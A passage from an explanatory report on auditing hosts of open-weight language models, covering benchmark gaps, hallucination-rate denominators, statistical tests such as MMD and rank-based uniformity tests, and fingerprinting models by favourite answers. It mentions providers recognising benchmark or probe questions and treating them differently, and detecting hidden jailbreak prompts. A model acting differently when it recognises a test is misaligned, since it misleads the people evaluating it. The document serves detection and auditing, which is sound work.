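Precision is best checked last, because the tester can't change it on someone else's machine and it rarely explains a large gap. On the September board, the five hosts of DeepSeek V4 Flash that declared 4-bit precision had a median GPQA score of 87.9%, compared with 89.0% for the eleven that declared 8-bit. Moustafa concludes that precision is a bad proxy for quality. The labels may also be misleading. According to Artificial Analysis, the published weights of a later version, V4.1 Flash, mix 4-bit and 8-bit numbers, so two hosts of such a model could run identical files and declare different precisions.

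To test for a precision fault, the tester runs the reference model at 8 and 4 bits and checks which version is closer to the host in total score and in which questions it gets wrong. Long answers make the comparison more sensitive. Moonshot AI uses competition maths because short benchmarks can miss errors caused by low precision or by the cache that stores earlier steps.

The pattern of a host's scores can help narrow down the cause of a gap. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, Sail Research's tool-use score was normal, at 75.2%, but its science score was about 19 points below the developer's. A broken parser would have lowered the tool-use score and left the science score normal. Truncated or reduced reasoning is a more likely cause, and the stop reasons and token counts would confirm or rule it out. If none of these tests accounts for a gap, the host may be serving a different model.

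### Faults that hosts found and fixed

In August 2025, Artificial Analysis compared hosts of gpt-oss-120b on the AIME 2025 maths competition. Six hosts scored 93.3%, Amazon 83.3% and Microsoft Azure 80.0%, according to the results as reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison. Lucas Pickup of Microsoft explained that Azure had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning-effort setting and ran every request at medium. Microsoft updated the software on all its servers. On the more recent gpt-oss-120b board, Azure's score is 97% of the reference.

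The worst score, 36.7%, came from CompactifAI, which sells compressed models. A June 2025 press release had said that its models "retain original accuracy" while cutting running costs by 50% to 80%. CompactifAI belongs to Multiverse Computing, whose cheap GLM-5.3 endpoint scored 96%, though that result was for a different model and test. Together AI tied for first on AIME but scored 81% on the newer index. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but a buyer can't rely on an old ranking.

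Other faults were in software or settings that many hosts share. Moonshot AI traced a significant portion of the complaints about low Kimi K2 Thinking scores to wrong sampling settings, and made its own service enforce the right ones. Debugging Kimi K2 on vLLM led to corrected prompt templates, but anyone still running an older copy of the model's files may have the old template. Careful evaluators run into such bugs too. Artificial Analysis had to apply a fix to the tool-call parser for its own reference copy of Meta's Muse Spark Open.

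Developers' own services can have faults too. Anthropic acknowledged that bugs had degraded some of Claude's answers between August and early September 2025. Claude is a closed model, but similar bugs could affect a developer's service that a tester uses as the reference.

In most of these cases, a mistake explains the low score at least as well as cost-cutting does. But all of these companies have public names and customers who complain. An anonymous provider might make the same mistakes and have less reason to look for them.

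### What a matching score leaves open

Average scores hide rare failures. If one request in 100 fails completely, a host that would otherwise score 90% scores 89.1%. Detecting that drop by comparing averages would take about 18,000 questions per side. For rare faults, it is more efficient to search the raw replies for symptoms such as empty answers, stray markup or text in the wrong language.

Accuracy scores can also leave out failed requests. OpenRouter averages only successful runs, so a buyer has to check the failure rate as well. On its gpt-oss-120b leaderboard, DeepInfra has 98% of the reference's accuracy, but it failed 31.6% of requests in OpenRouter's separate reliability measurements.

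A good score is weak evidence of abilities that the benchmark doesn't cover. For example, neither GPQA nor TAU-Bench measures how often a model makes factual errors in open-ended answers.

The benchmark questions are public, and OpenRouter warns that models may have seen GPQA questions in training. That matters less when comparing hosts than when comparing models, since every honest host serves the same weights. The greater worry is that a host could recognise the questions and handle them differently from other requests. Hosts would have an incentive to do this because OpenRouter uses its tool-use scores to decide where to send requests that involve tools.

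Almost all of this evidence comes from named companies, and the hosts on OpenRouter's board have also been through its application process. The figure of five poor endpoints in 51 therefore can't be used as an estimate for anonymous providers, so a buyer has to test their endpoints directly. One model on OpenRouter's GPQA leaderboard scores 90.1% at an average cost of 1.1 cents per question. At that price, a full run, which is enough to detect gross faults, costs about $2.20 per endpoint. Detecting a three-point drop takes 1,770 questions and costs about $20.

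## Measuring hallucination rates by provider

In judging a provider, a hallucination is a confident statement that is false or that the supplied text does not support. Evaluators should count the two kinds separately because their rates can differ greatly. In *HalluScore* (2026), GPT-5 made factual errors in 25.15% of its responses but was unfaithful to the prompt in 0.73%.

A tester measuring hallucination rates should sort replies into right, wrong, declined and failed, and report all four counts. An automated grader may mark refusals, empty replies, sentences cut off by a length limit and lines of stray markup as wrong, though none of these is a hallucination. Some refusals don't come from the model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists safety wrappers among the things that vary between hosts of open-weight models, and a filter that blocks a medical question can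 make the model look cautious.

### Three rates from the same answers

Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and 300 wrong, and declines 100. Its hallucination rate is 30%, 33% or 75%, depending on the denominator. Now suppose a host's setup makes the model decline another 100 questions that it used to get right. The model is less useful and makes just as many false statements, but the three rates move in different directions:

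| Wrong answers as a share of | 600 right, 300 wrong, 100 declined | 500 right, 300 wrong, 200 declined |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 30% | 30% |
| Attempted questions | 33% | 37.5% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 75% | 60% |

Current benchmarks use three different denominators to calculate hallucination rates. *HalluScore* divides by all responses, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* does the same for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Vectara, a company that ranks models on how faithfully they summarise articles, divides by the number of articles a model agreed to summarise and reports the answer rate separately. AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 factual questions (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), divides by the number of questions a model did not answer correctly.

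A model can do well on that last measure even if it answers few questions correctly. The tiny LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest hallucination rate, 8%, on the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), presumably because it declines to answer most of the questions it would otherwise get wrong.

A model's hallucination rate can depend more on how often it guesses than on how many questions it can answer correctly. In OpenAI's example, one model answered 22% of SimpleQA questions correctly, got 26% wrong and declined 52%, while another answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and declined 1%. *KGHaluBench* (2026) found the same pattern in two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which both gave correct answers 38.8% of the time but had hallucination rates of 30% and 58.7%, respectively. A host could therefore change the rate a lot without changing the weights,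 for example by adding a hidden instruction to always give an answer.

### The lack of direct comparisons

No careful study seems to have compared hallucination rates across hosts of the same open-weight model. The only published figures that come close are in *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026), a blog post from CodingFleet, a company that sells access to models. It gives DeepSeek V3.2 a rate of 5.8% on DeepInfra and 6.3% on OpenRouter, and Llama 3.3 70B a rate of 4.9% on Together AI and 4.1% on OpenRouter. CodingFleet doesn't say who took these measurements, and the OpenRouter figures may combine results from several hosts.

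If the numbers come from Vectara's current set of about 7,700 articles, the first gap is 1.3 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. The second gap is 2.4 standard errors, but it means little unless we know how the runs differed.

Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* ranks models rather than the hosts that serve them. Vectara says it ran some open-weight models from downloaded weights and reached others through Together AI, Replicate or OpenRouter, so a fault at one of those hosts would count against the model. Artificial Analysis compares hosts, but its index doesn't measure hallucination. Zhang and colleagues tested accuracy rather than hallucination, and found that some resellers of closed models did much worse than the official services on medical questions.

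The closest evidence comes mostly from researchers who ran open-weight models on their own machines with different settings. These experiments indicate how much harm a setting can do, but not how many hosts, especially anonymous ones, use it.

### Serving software and precision

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 open-weight models with questions about documents generated from a database of known facts. Some questions were about things that appeared nowhere in the documents, or about details that a document left out. Any specific answer to one of these questions was made up, so a program could score the responses.

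With 32,000 tokens of documents at temperature 0, DeepSeek V3.1 made up answers to 14.38% of these questions on AMD servers and 6.35% on Nvidia servers. Hardware made little difference for other models, so Roig suspects the difference came from the vLLM versions, which dated from October and December 2025. Qwen3 235B scored 24.01% and 21.63% on two servers of the same type, so a gap of about two points can be normal variation, but DeepSeek's eight-point gap probably isn't.

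Serving software seems to affect scores on short factual questions less than scores in maths. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five models in six serving programs and measured the 16.6-point swing in maths scores that Verma cites. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall, each model's score varied by only 0.4 to 1.4 points across the programs. But three of the five models scored below 6% in every program, so their scores had little room to fall.

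Lower precision appears to do little harm at 8 bits but sometimes a lot at 4 bits. In Roig's tests, an 8-bit version of Qwen3 235B made up answers 2.4 points more often than the full-precision version on Nvidia servers and 4.1 points more often on AMD. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, had five Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models write 100 biographies each. One 8-bit method raised the average factuality score by 0.8 points and another lowered it by 0.1. Three 4-bit methods lowered it by 1.3, 1.9 and 2.1 points, and only the 2.1-point drop was statistically significant.

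Most of that loss came from replies with no checkable claim, which the scoring treats as errors. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of such replies rose from 29% at 16 bits to 52% with the 4-bit method BNB-nf4. A tester who counted only false statements might even have found fewer errors with the 4-bit version.

Quantization can raise hallucination rates much more in very small models. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) measured how often coding models name software packages that don't exist. For a model with 0.5 billion parameters, the rate rose from 53.6% at full precision to 98.8% at 4 bits.

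The wording of the questions also affects the results. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) tested models quantized to 4 bits and below. The models' answers stayed stable under honest and neutral prompts, but deceptive prompts easily led them to give false answers. A test with only plain questions would miss this, so it is worth including some with misleading wording or a false premise.

### Long documents and shortened reasoning

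Models hallucinate more when given more text. In Roig's tests, the lowest hallucination rate was 1.19% with 32,000 tokens of documents. The lowest rate nearly tripled at 128,000 tokens, and every model tested at 200,000 tokens exceeded 10%.

Low precision can make long documents even harder for models. Mekala and colleagues asked models to find facts hidden in long texts. At 128,000 tokens, 4-bit versions lost up to 23 points of accuracy on average across models. On a multilingual version of the task, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59 points with BNB-nf4, while Qwen 2.5 72B gained 0.6 with the same method. It is therefore hard to judge a host from a 4-bit label without testing the particular model it serves.

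A host may also cut a document short without telling the user. Artificial Analysis found that restricted context windows on some gpt-oss-120b hosts truncated its long-document tasks, but no study seems to have measured the effect on hallucination. Roig's figures on questions about absent facts allow a rough estimate, because the model can't see text that the host cuts. Qwen3 235B made up answers to about 23% of such questions, and GLM 4.5 to less than 2%. If a host dropped half the relevant facts and these rates held, Qwen3 would invent answers to about 11 more questions in 100, and GLM 4.5 to about one more.

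Shortening a model's reasoning probably increases hallucination on many tasks, although CodingFleet argues that reasoning itself increases hallucination. Its evidence includes Vectara's summarization results, in which DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, hallucinated in 11.3% of summaries, compared with 5.3% for DeepSeek V3.2. But these are different models, so something other than reasoning could explain the gap.

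In comparisons within one model, more reasoning reduced hallucination or had no clear effect. On Vectara's August 2025 board, GPT-5 hallucinated in 1.4% of summaries at high reasoning effort and 4.9% at minimal effort. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 4.5% with reasoning and 4.4% without. *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* (2026) tested ten small models on turning 716 plain-language requests into technical requirements for a computing service. When the prompt contained no worked examples, reasoning reduced the rate of unsupported requirements for all ten.

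### Losses that an average hides

A small drop in the average can hide a large drop on one kind of request. If one in ten test questions involves a 128,000-token document and a host scores 23 points lower on those, its overall score falls by 2.3 points. Someone who uses the host to read long contracts would get the full 23-point drop.

The same applies to rare facts, although low precision may not damage them most. Mekala and colleagues found the largest drop, up to 3.7 points, on biographies of the most frequently mentioned people. They suggest that the models already did so badly on obscure people that their scores had little room to fall.

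The facts most at risk may be those that a model doesn't always get right. To find them, a tester can run the reference several times and keep the questions it answers correctly in most runs but not all. The tester then needs to run the reference again for the comparison, since some questions will have qualified through lucky guesses.

### Running the comparison

The public part of AA-Omniscience is a reasonable source of factual questions. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions correlated almost perfectly (r = 0.991). The prompt, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces, allows the model to say it doesn't know: "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". For questions about documents, a tester can follow Roig and generate new documents for each test, so that the host can't recognise them.

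The host and the reference should get identical questions and settings over the same period, with several runs spread across different days, because testing on a single day can miss changes in a model's output. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) sent 70 prompts to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a closed model, five times a day on two days. Within each day, the model's verdict on each prompt stayed the same. Between the two days, the verdict changed on one prompt through one of Google's access routes and on two through the other, although the model's name stayed the same.

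Before grading, the tester removes the provider names and shuffles the answers so that the grader can't favour either side. The tester then has to combine the repeated runs into one result per question. With five runs, for example, a question could count as an error if at least three of the answers contain a hallucination. Running 1,000 questions five times still gives only 1,000 comparisons.

Suppose the host hallucinates on 300 of 1,000 questions and the reference on 270. If these were independent samples, the 3-point gap would be only 1.5 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.14. But the two deployments answered the same questions, and both got 240 of them wrong. That leaves 60 errors by the host alone and 30 by the reference alone. McNemar's statistic, in its squared form, is

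$$\frac{(60-30)^2}{60+30}=\frac{900}{90}=10$$

which gives a p-value of about 0.002. That is just strong enough to survive testing 20 hosts. The 95% confidence interval for the extra hallucination is about 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points.

The tester should repeat the test on correct answers, because a host can reduce its hallucination rate by declining more often. A big shift between wrong and declined answers could also come from hidden instructions or a different model. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Claude models gave a wrong answer to 11%, on average, of the questions they failed to answer correctly and declined the rest, while the smaller Gemma models gave a wrong answer to 89% to 97%.

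### Checking the grader

Most factual tests use another language model as the grader, and graders can disagree badly. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) had Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro score the same 102,492 outputs. In more than 3,300 cases, one gave a 1 and the other a 5. Kimi was generally more lenient about faithfulness, so a tester who graded the host with one model and the reference with the other could find a gap caused only by the difference in graders.

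Graders can also be very accurate on a suitable task. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models about his life and checked the answers himself. The best AI graders spotted the errors with an F1 score of 0.93. Small 4-bit graders that reasoned step by step did much worse in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026), with F1 scores as low as 0.321. The grader should therefore be a capable model on a trusted host, and the tester should first compare it with human grading, as Jackson and colleagues did with four candidates.

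If a grader has the same error rates for two providers, the measured gap between their hallucination rates is usually smaller than the true gap. Suppose the grader catches 90% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 5% of other answers. True rates of 10% and 7% would be measured as 13.5% and about 11%, a gap of about 2.5 points instead of 3. Errors that mostly affect one provider are more dangerous. For example, one provider's prompt template might lead to longer answers, which the grader might wrongly flag more often.

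A person can check all 90 questions behind the McNemar result by hand, without knowing whether each answer came from the host or the reference. Suppose 18 of the host's 60 errors turn out to be correct answers in unusual wording, along with 4 of the reference's 30. That leaves 42 errors for the host and 26 for the reference, and the p-value rises to about 0.05, which is too weak to accuse one host out of 20 tested.

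The 910 questions on which the grades agree also need a spot check, because the grader may have missed a hallucination on one side. If a person checks 100 at random and finds no mistakes, as many as 3% of the 910, or about 27 questions, could still be misgraded. That is nearly as large as the difference between 60 and 30. Checking 300 without finding a mistake lowers the limit to about 1%, or 9 questions.

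## Testing whether a provider's outputs match the claimed model

Benchmarks and hallucination tests grade each answer, so they miss changes that don't affect the grades. For example, a host might serve a fine-tuned version of the model that does just as well on science questions but recommends different software packages. A tester can detect such changes with a two-sample test, which checks whether the host's answers and the reference model's answers could have come from the same probability distribution. The test doesn't require an answer key, so the tester can use any prompts, including ones from their own work.

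### How Model Equality Testing works

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this idea into a practical procedure:

1. Choose the prompts. Their standard set has 25 fragments of Wikipedia text in five languages, with an instruction to continue the paragraph.
2. Sample about ten answers per prompt from each side at temperature 1, up to 50 tokens each. That makes 250 answers from the host and 250 from the reference.
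3. Calculate the distance between the two sets of answers.
4. Shuffle the labels that mark which side each answer came from, recalculate the distance, and repeat many times. If 11 of 1,000 shuffles produce a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is about 0.011.

The distance is called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It uses a kernel, a function $k$ that measures how similar two answers are. If $x$ and $x'$ are two answers from the reference $P$, and $y$ and $y'$ are two from the host $Q$, then

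$$\text{MMD}^2(P,Q)=E[k(x,x')]+E[k(y,y')]-2\,E[k(x,y)]$$

where $E$ means the average over random draws. If the host runs the same model in the same way, answers are as similar between the two sides as within each side, and the result is zero.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The reference gives each half the time, while the host gives them 80% and 20% of the time. The simplest kernel is 1 if two answers match exactly and 0 otherwise. Two reference answers match with probability $0.5^2+0.5^2=0.5$, two host answers with probability $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$, and one from each side with probability $0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.2=0.5$. The squared discrepancy is therefore $0.5+0.68-2\times0.5=0.18$.

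Exact matching works badly for longer answers because two 50-token texts are rarely identical, even when they come from the same model. Gao and colleagues got the best results with a kernel that counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. It needs far fewer samples, but it only compares how often each token appears at each position and ignores which tokens appear together. A host that answers "red car" half the time and "blue van" the other half would look identical to one that answers "red van" and "blue car" equally often.

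### What the test detects

Gao and colleagues ran the test on altered versions of five open-weight models. The alterations were lower precision and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text so a provider can recognise it later. The test's median power was 77.4% at the 0.05 threshold.

Power was lower when they compared characters instead of tokens, which is often necessary because many hosts return only text. With Llama 3.1 8B as the claimed model, it depended heavily on what the host was running instead:

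| What the host runs | Power |
|---|---|
| OLMo 7B or GPT-4o mini | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B at 4 bits | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B, the previous version | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with a watermark | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B at 8 bits | 7% |

The 7% detection rate for the 8-bit version is barely above the false-positive rate. Missing that version may matter little to a buyer, since Kübler and colleagues found that an 8-bit version of the same model was no less accurate overall. A host that sells Llama 3.1 70B but serves the much cheaper 8B version is more worrying, and the test caught that substitution only 53% of the time.

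Collecting more answers per prompt makes the test more sensitive. For Llama 3 8B, going from 10 to 50 answers raised the test's power to detect the 8-bit version from 30% to 96%. The model also matters, since the test detected 8-bit Llama 3.1 70B 99% of the time with only 10 answers per prompt. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) likewise found that detecting lower precision depends on both the model and the prompts.

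Fine-tuning was easy to detect. After one pass over 1,000 training examples, statistical power was already above 50%, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

### The 2024 audit of Llama endpoints

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine companies serving four Llama models. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights, at a threshold of 0.01, in at least half of ten repeated tests. Eleven endpoints failed, including four from Perplexity and three or four from Amazon, since the paper's tables give different results for one endpoint. Every endpoint from Azure, DeepInfra and Together AI passed. Liang, one of Gao's co-authors, co-founded Together AI, but according to the paper, no provider saw the results before publication.

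The outputs of Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Perplexity's answers were also less varied, as they would be if it had used a lower temperature than the researchers requested. But a lower temperature would not explain why its Llama 3.1 8B got only 6% of coding answers right, when the 32-bit reference got 67%.

The audit covered only well-known companies, and it is out of date because they have since replaced the models and much of the software. The closest evidence on anonymous sellers comes from Zhang and colleagues, who used the test to compare three resellers of closed models with the official services. One reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini failed on maths and science questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed on the maths questions at all three resellers, but the researchers warn that a pass does not certify an endpoint, because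 the test covers only the sampled answers.

### Ranking a host's answer among reference answers

A host can easily notice someone sending the same prompt ten times, so the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses each prompt only once. The tester sends the host 100 ordinary chat prompts, generates 100 answers to each on a self-hosted copy of the claimed model, and checks where the host's answer ranks among them.

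To rank the answers, the tester scores each one using the reference model. At every step, the model orders all possible next tokens from most to least likely, and a token's rank is its place in that order. An answer's score is the average natural logarithm of its tokens' ranks, so answers with less likely tokens score higher. For example, an answer whose tokens have ranks 1, 1, 3, 1 and 2 scores $(\ln 3+\ln 2)/5\approx0.36$.

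If the host runs the claimed model, its answer comes from the same distribution as the reference answers, so it is equally likely to rank in any of the 101 places among them. For each prompt, let $r$ be the fraction of reference answers that score below the host's, with ties broken at random. Over many prompts, an honest host's values of $r$ should spread evenly between 0 and 1. A model that picks unlikely words too often will produce values closer to 1.

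The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how uneven they are. With the $n$ values sorted from the smallest, $r_1$, to the largest, $r_n$, it is

$$W=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_i-\frac{i-0.5}{n}\right)^2+\frac{1}{12n}$$

For four prompts, values spread perfectly evenly from 0 to 1 (0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875) give the minimum of 0.02. Values of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.38, which is just short of significance at the 0.05 level with so few prompts. The same pattern over 100 prompts would be overwhelming evidence.

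Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests that went to an altered model from none to all, and averaged the power over that range. On this scale, a useless test scores about 0.05 and an excellent one close to 1. They gave MMD the same budget of 100 requests, as ten prompts sent ten times each:

| Alteration | Rank test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B at 4 bits | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B at 4 bits | 0.64 | 0.63 |
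| Mistral 7B at 4 bits | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| The same three models at 8 bits | 0.05 to 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| Hidden jailbreak prompt | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 |

The rank test and MMD both easily detected hidden jailbreak prompts, which are instructions designed to make a model ignore its safety training, but neither could reliably detect 8-bit versions of a model. The rank test also did better than MMD when the host replaced the whole model with another. But Gao and colleagues used 250 answers per side and longer texts, so the rank test's advantage with less data may not hold with more.

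The rank test detected harmful fine-tuning within the first pass over 500 training examples. It detected fine-tuning on a harmless dataset just as early, so a positive result doesn't show whether the host's fine-tuning was harmful.

The choice of prompts strongly affected the results. For 4-bit Gemma, the rank test scored 0.39 on chat prompts, 0.30 on maths and only 0.14 on code. A tester should therefore try out candidate prompts by comparing the reference model with a deliberately altered copy.

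Zhu and colleagues also tested a few live endpoints. The rank test flagged Llama 3.2 3B in 96% of repeated tests at Nebius and 99% at Novita, but flagged Gemma 2 9B at Nebius in only 31%. As a control, they ran the genuine models on a different type of GPU. The rank test flagged these in 6% to 9% of tests and MMD flagged them in 8% to 14%, so a harmless hardware change can raise the false-positive rate above the intended 5%.

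### Random digits and long texts

*Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, measures how much a host's answers differ from the reference, both on average and in the worst runs.

To measure the average, they use 12 prompts that ask the model to pick a digit at random from a short list, sometimes with stated odds. The tester sends each prompt 50 times at temperature 1 and counts the digits. The reference needs only one request per prompt because it returns log probabilities. If the host picks digit $i$ with probability $\theta_i$ and the reference with probability $\pi_i$, the distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

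$$D=\sum_i\theta_i\ln\frac{\theta_i}{\pi_i}$$

In the earlier example with two answers, this is $0.8\ln(0.8/0.5)+0.2\ln(0.2/0.5)\approx0.19$. Even an honest host would get a slightly positive estimate from 50 samples, so the researchers simulate honest hosts and subtract the simulated hosts' average estimate. They call the mean over the 12 prompts the average fidelity loss.

To look for extreme loss, the researchers had the host write 500 tokens and sent the text to the reference model for scoring. A token's surprisal is minus its log probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. From each token's surprisal, the researchers subtracted the expected surprisal at that point under the reference model. These differences should average close to zero if the host runs the same model. The absolute value of the average is the drift for that run. The researchers did 20 runs per host and looked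 at those with the largest drift.

In August 2026, they tested seven endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash, using DeepSeek's own service as the reference. They also ran Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out on a command line:

| Endpoint | Average loss | Median drift | 95th percentile of drift | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.00 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 53.9% |
| Aliyun | 0.57 | 0.008 | 0.022 | 50.6% |
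| StreamLake | 0.30 | 0.004 | 0.048 | 58.4% |
| Baidu Qianfan | 0.19 | 0.006 | 0.017 | 42.7% |
| Ark | 0.16 | 0.007 | 0.026 | 59.6% |
| DigitalOcean | 0.13 | 0.009 | 0.054 | 37.1% |
| DeepInfra | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 51.7% |

All six outside hosts differed significantly from DeepSeek in average loss. If two digits should be equally likely, a host that picks one of them 74% of the time would have a loss of 0.12, and a host that picks it 97% of the time would have a loss of 0.57.

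The mismatch has at least two innocent explanations. The saved records don't include top-p, a common setting that discards the least likely tokens, and a host with a different default could skew the digits a lot while running the right weights. The reference could also be off, since DeepSeek may not be running exactly what it published. A self-hosted reference for V4 Flash would help settle this.

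The ranking was different for the long texts. StreamLake had the lowest median drift but the second-highest 95th percentile, which suggests its endpoint is usually normal but occasionally far off. With only 20 runs, though, that percentile depends on the two worst. The drift measure can also miss a change if odd word choices raise average surprisal and more predictable writing lowers it by a similar amount.

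### Honest hosts with different settings

All three tests compare a host with a narrowly defined correct setup. Honest hosts may differ from it because they apply their own default temperature, penalties for repeated words or system prompts. Pooling all acceptable setups, as with the baseline for normal variation, allows for these differences but makes the tests somewhat less sensitive.

In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured how much less sensitive tests become when they must tolerate acceptable differences in setup. They ran the claimed models under 16 to 19 acceptable setups and set each test's threshold high enough that at least 95% of honest audits would pass under every setup. At those thresholds, with 200 requests, neither the rank test nor MMD could detect a host that answered 10% of requests with another model.

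The researchers' own method adjusts for sampling settings before checking for a substitute model. It scores each answer on a self-hosted copy of the claimed model and finds the temperature at which the batch as a whole looks normal. It then counts the answers that still look very unlikely, since a change of settings tends to shift every answer, while a substitute model produces individual outliers. The false-positive rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 endpoints that the researchers considered honest. They had judged honesty from the hosts' documentation and a short check of the temperature setting, so those endpoints could have included a well-hidden substitution.

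When Mei and colleagues left the penalty settings out of their list of acceptable setups, their method flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 27% of tests on short answers. The full list fixed that, but the method still almost never flagged 4-bit hosts on short answers, and it nearly always missed one deployment of the previous Qwen release on long ones.

### Choosing between the tests

None of the three main tests needs log probabilities from the host, so a tester can use them on an anonymous endpoint that returns only text. They differ more in what they require of the reference:

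| Test | Requests to the host | Required from the reference | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 200 to 250 per test, and ten tests for a verdict in the 2024 audit | An equal number of answers, as text | 8-bit versions of some models, close relatives of the claimed model |
| Rank-based uniformity test | 100 | 10,000 answers and the rank of every token, so in practice a self-hosted copy | 8-bit versions of some models, 4-bit versions on unsuitable prompts |
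| Ventor-QTest | 600 one-token requests and 20 long texts | Log probabilities, including for text that the host wrote | Faults in tool calls, images and long documents |

The rank test is the best choice for someone who already has a self-hosted copy, because it sends few requests, which look like ordinary traffic. Model Equality Testing suits a tester who can get only text from the reference, such as through the developer's service. The digit test in Ventor-QTest works well as a quick screen. It cost about a third of a cent per host and has an estimated 90% power to detect an average loss of 0.03. The long texts are more demanding because they need 10,000 scoring requests to the reference per host.

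Zhu and colleagues did not test their method against a host that knows how it works. A host could recognise requests for random digits and answer them with the genuine model. It could also use a substitute for only some requests, which would take larger samples to detect.

### Why a difference proves neither harm nor intent

With enough samples, a tester can detect differences that no user would care about. Suppose the reference model gives each of two equally good answers half the time, and the host's model gives one of them 52% of the time. About 9,800 answers from each would be enough to detect this difference with 80% power. A small p-value means a difference probably exists, but the tester has to look at the distance between the two output distributions to judge how large it is.

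A large distance can have a trivial cause. In Zhu and colleagues' audit, MMD flagged Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service in every test, while the rank test flagged it in only 19%. The service omitted the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. Because MMD compared texts position by position, almost every character counted as a mismatch. When the researchers restored the space, MMD flagged the endpoint in 21% of tests.

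Distance is also a mediocre guide to quality. In the 2024 audit, it explained about 39% of the variation in how much coding accuracy differed between endpoints. Some endpoints far from the reference were no worse. Amazon's Llama 3 8B, for example, failed the audit but solved 19% of the coding problems, compared with 17% for Meta's weights.

Wu and colleagues found even less of a connection between average loss and benchmark scores. All seven DeepSeek endpoints scored between 69.7% and 74.7% on GPQA Diamond, with overlapping margins of error. On Terminal-Bench, Aliyun came within four points of DeepSeek itself despite having by far the highest average loss, while Ark and StreamLake scored higher than DeepSeek. Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, so the standard error of a gap between two hosts is about seven points, and most of these differences could be chance.

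DigitalOcean's result is harder to dismiss because it had both the most extreme drift and the lowest Terminal-Bench score. Its pass rate fell from 83% on the shortest quarter of tasks to 14% on the longest. The researchers suggest that occasional bad output has more chances to make a long task fail. But 47 of its 56 failures were timeouts, so a slow server could explain most of the shortfall even if every output matched the claimed model.

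Passing an equality test does not prove that a service is safe, either. The essay *the name is not the model* describes a case in which the part of the service that decided the safety outcome sat outside the model's weights. It argues that an equality test could approve the weights and miss that part. Whether the test misses it depends on the prompts, because a safety filter's effect will show up in the answers if the tester includes requests that trigger it.

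None of these tests can establish intent, because a bug and a deliberate alteration can change the text in the same way. They can help narrow down the cause if the tester also measures how far the host's answers are from those of altered copies of the reference model. If none of the copies comes close, the next step is to identify which other model the answers resemble. To find out whether the difference is harmful, the tester has to score the host on the task it will be used for.

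## Identifying the model behind an endpoint from short answers

Once a tester knows that a host's answers differ from the claimed model's, they can try to find out which model the answers do resemble. The cheapest way is to ask short questions with many acceptable answers, such as "Name a bird", and compare the replies with those of every model the host might be running. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) collected such answers from 165 models for $34.44, or 21 cents per model.

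### Why favourite answers work better than names

Language models are bad at choosing at random. When Bruckner asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 most often answered 47 and Llama 3.3 most often answered 53. For a typical model and question, the most common answer made up 71% of replies. These patterns come from a model's vocabulary, training data and later tuning, so a substitute model has different patterns.

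Different models often give the same short answers. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) put 96 questions to 105 models, up to eight times each. Asked for a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time, so that question barely helps to tell them apart. Questions without an obvious answer are more useful. When the models were asked for a virtue, the most common answer, "honesty", made up only 23% of responses, and the most common reptile made up 27%. Individual models also tend to repeat their unusual answers. Claude Fable 5, for example, answered "gouda" all eight times it was asked for a cheese.

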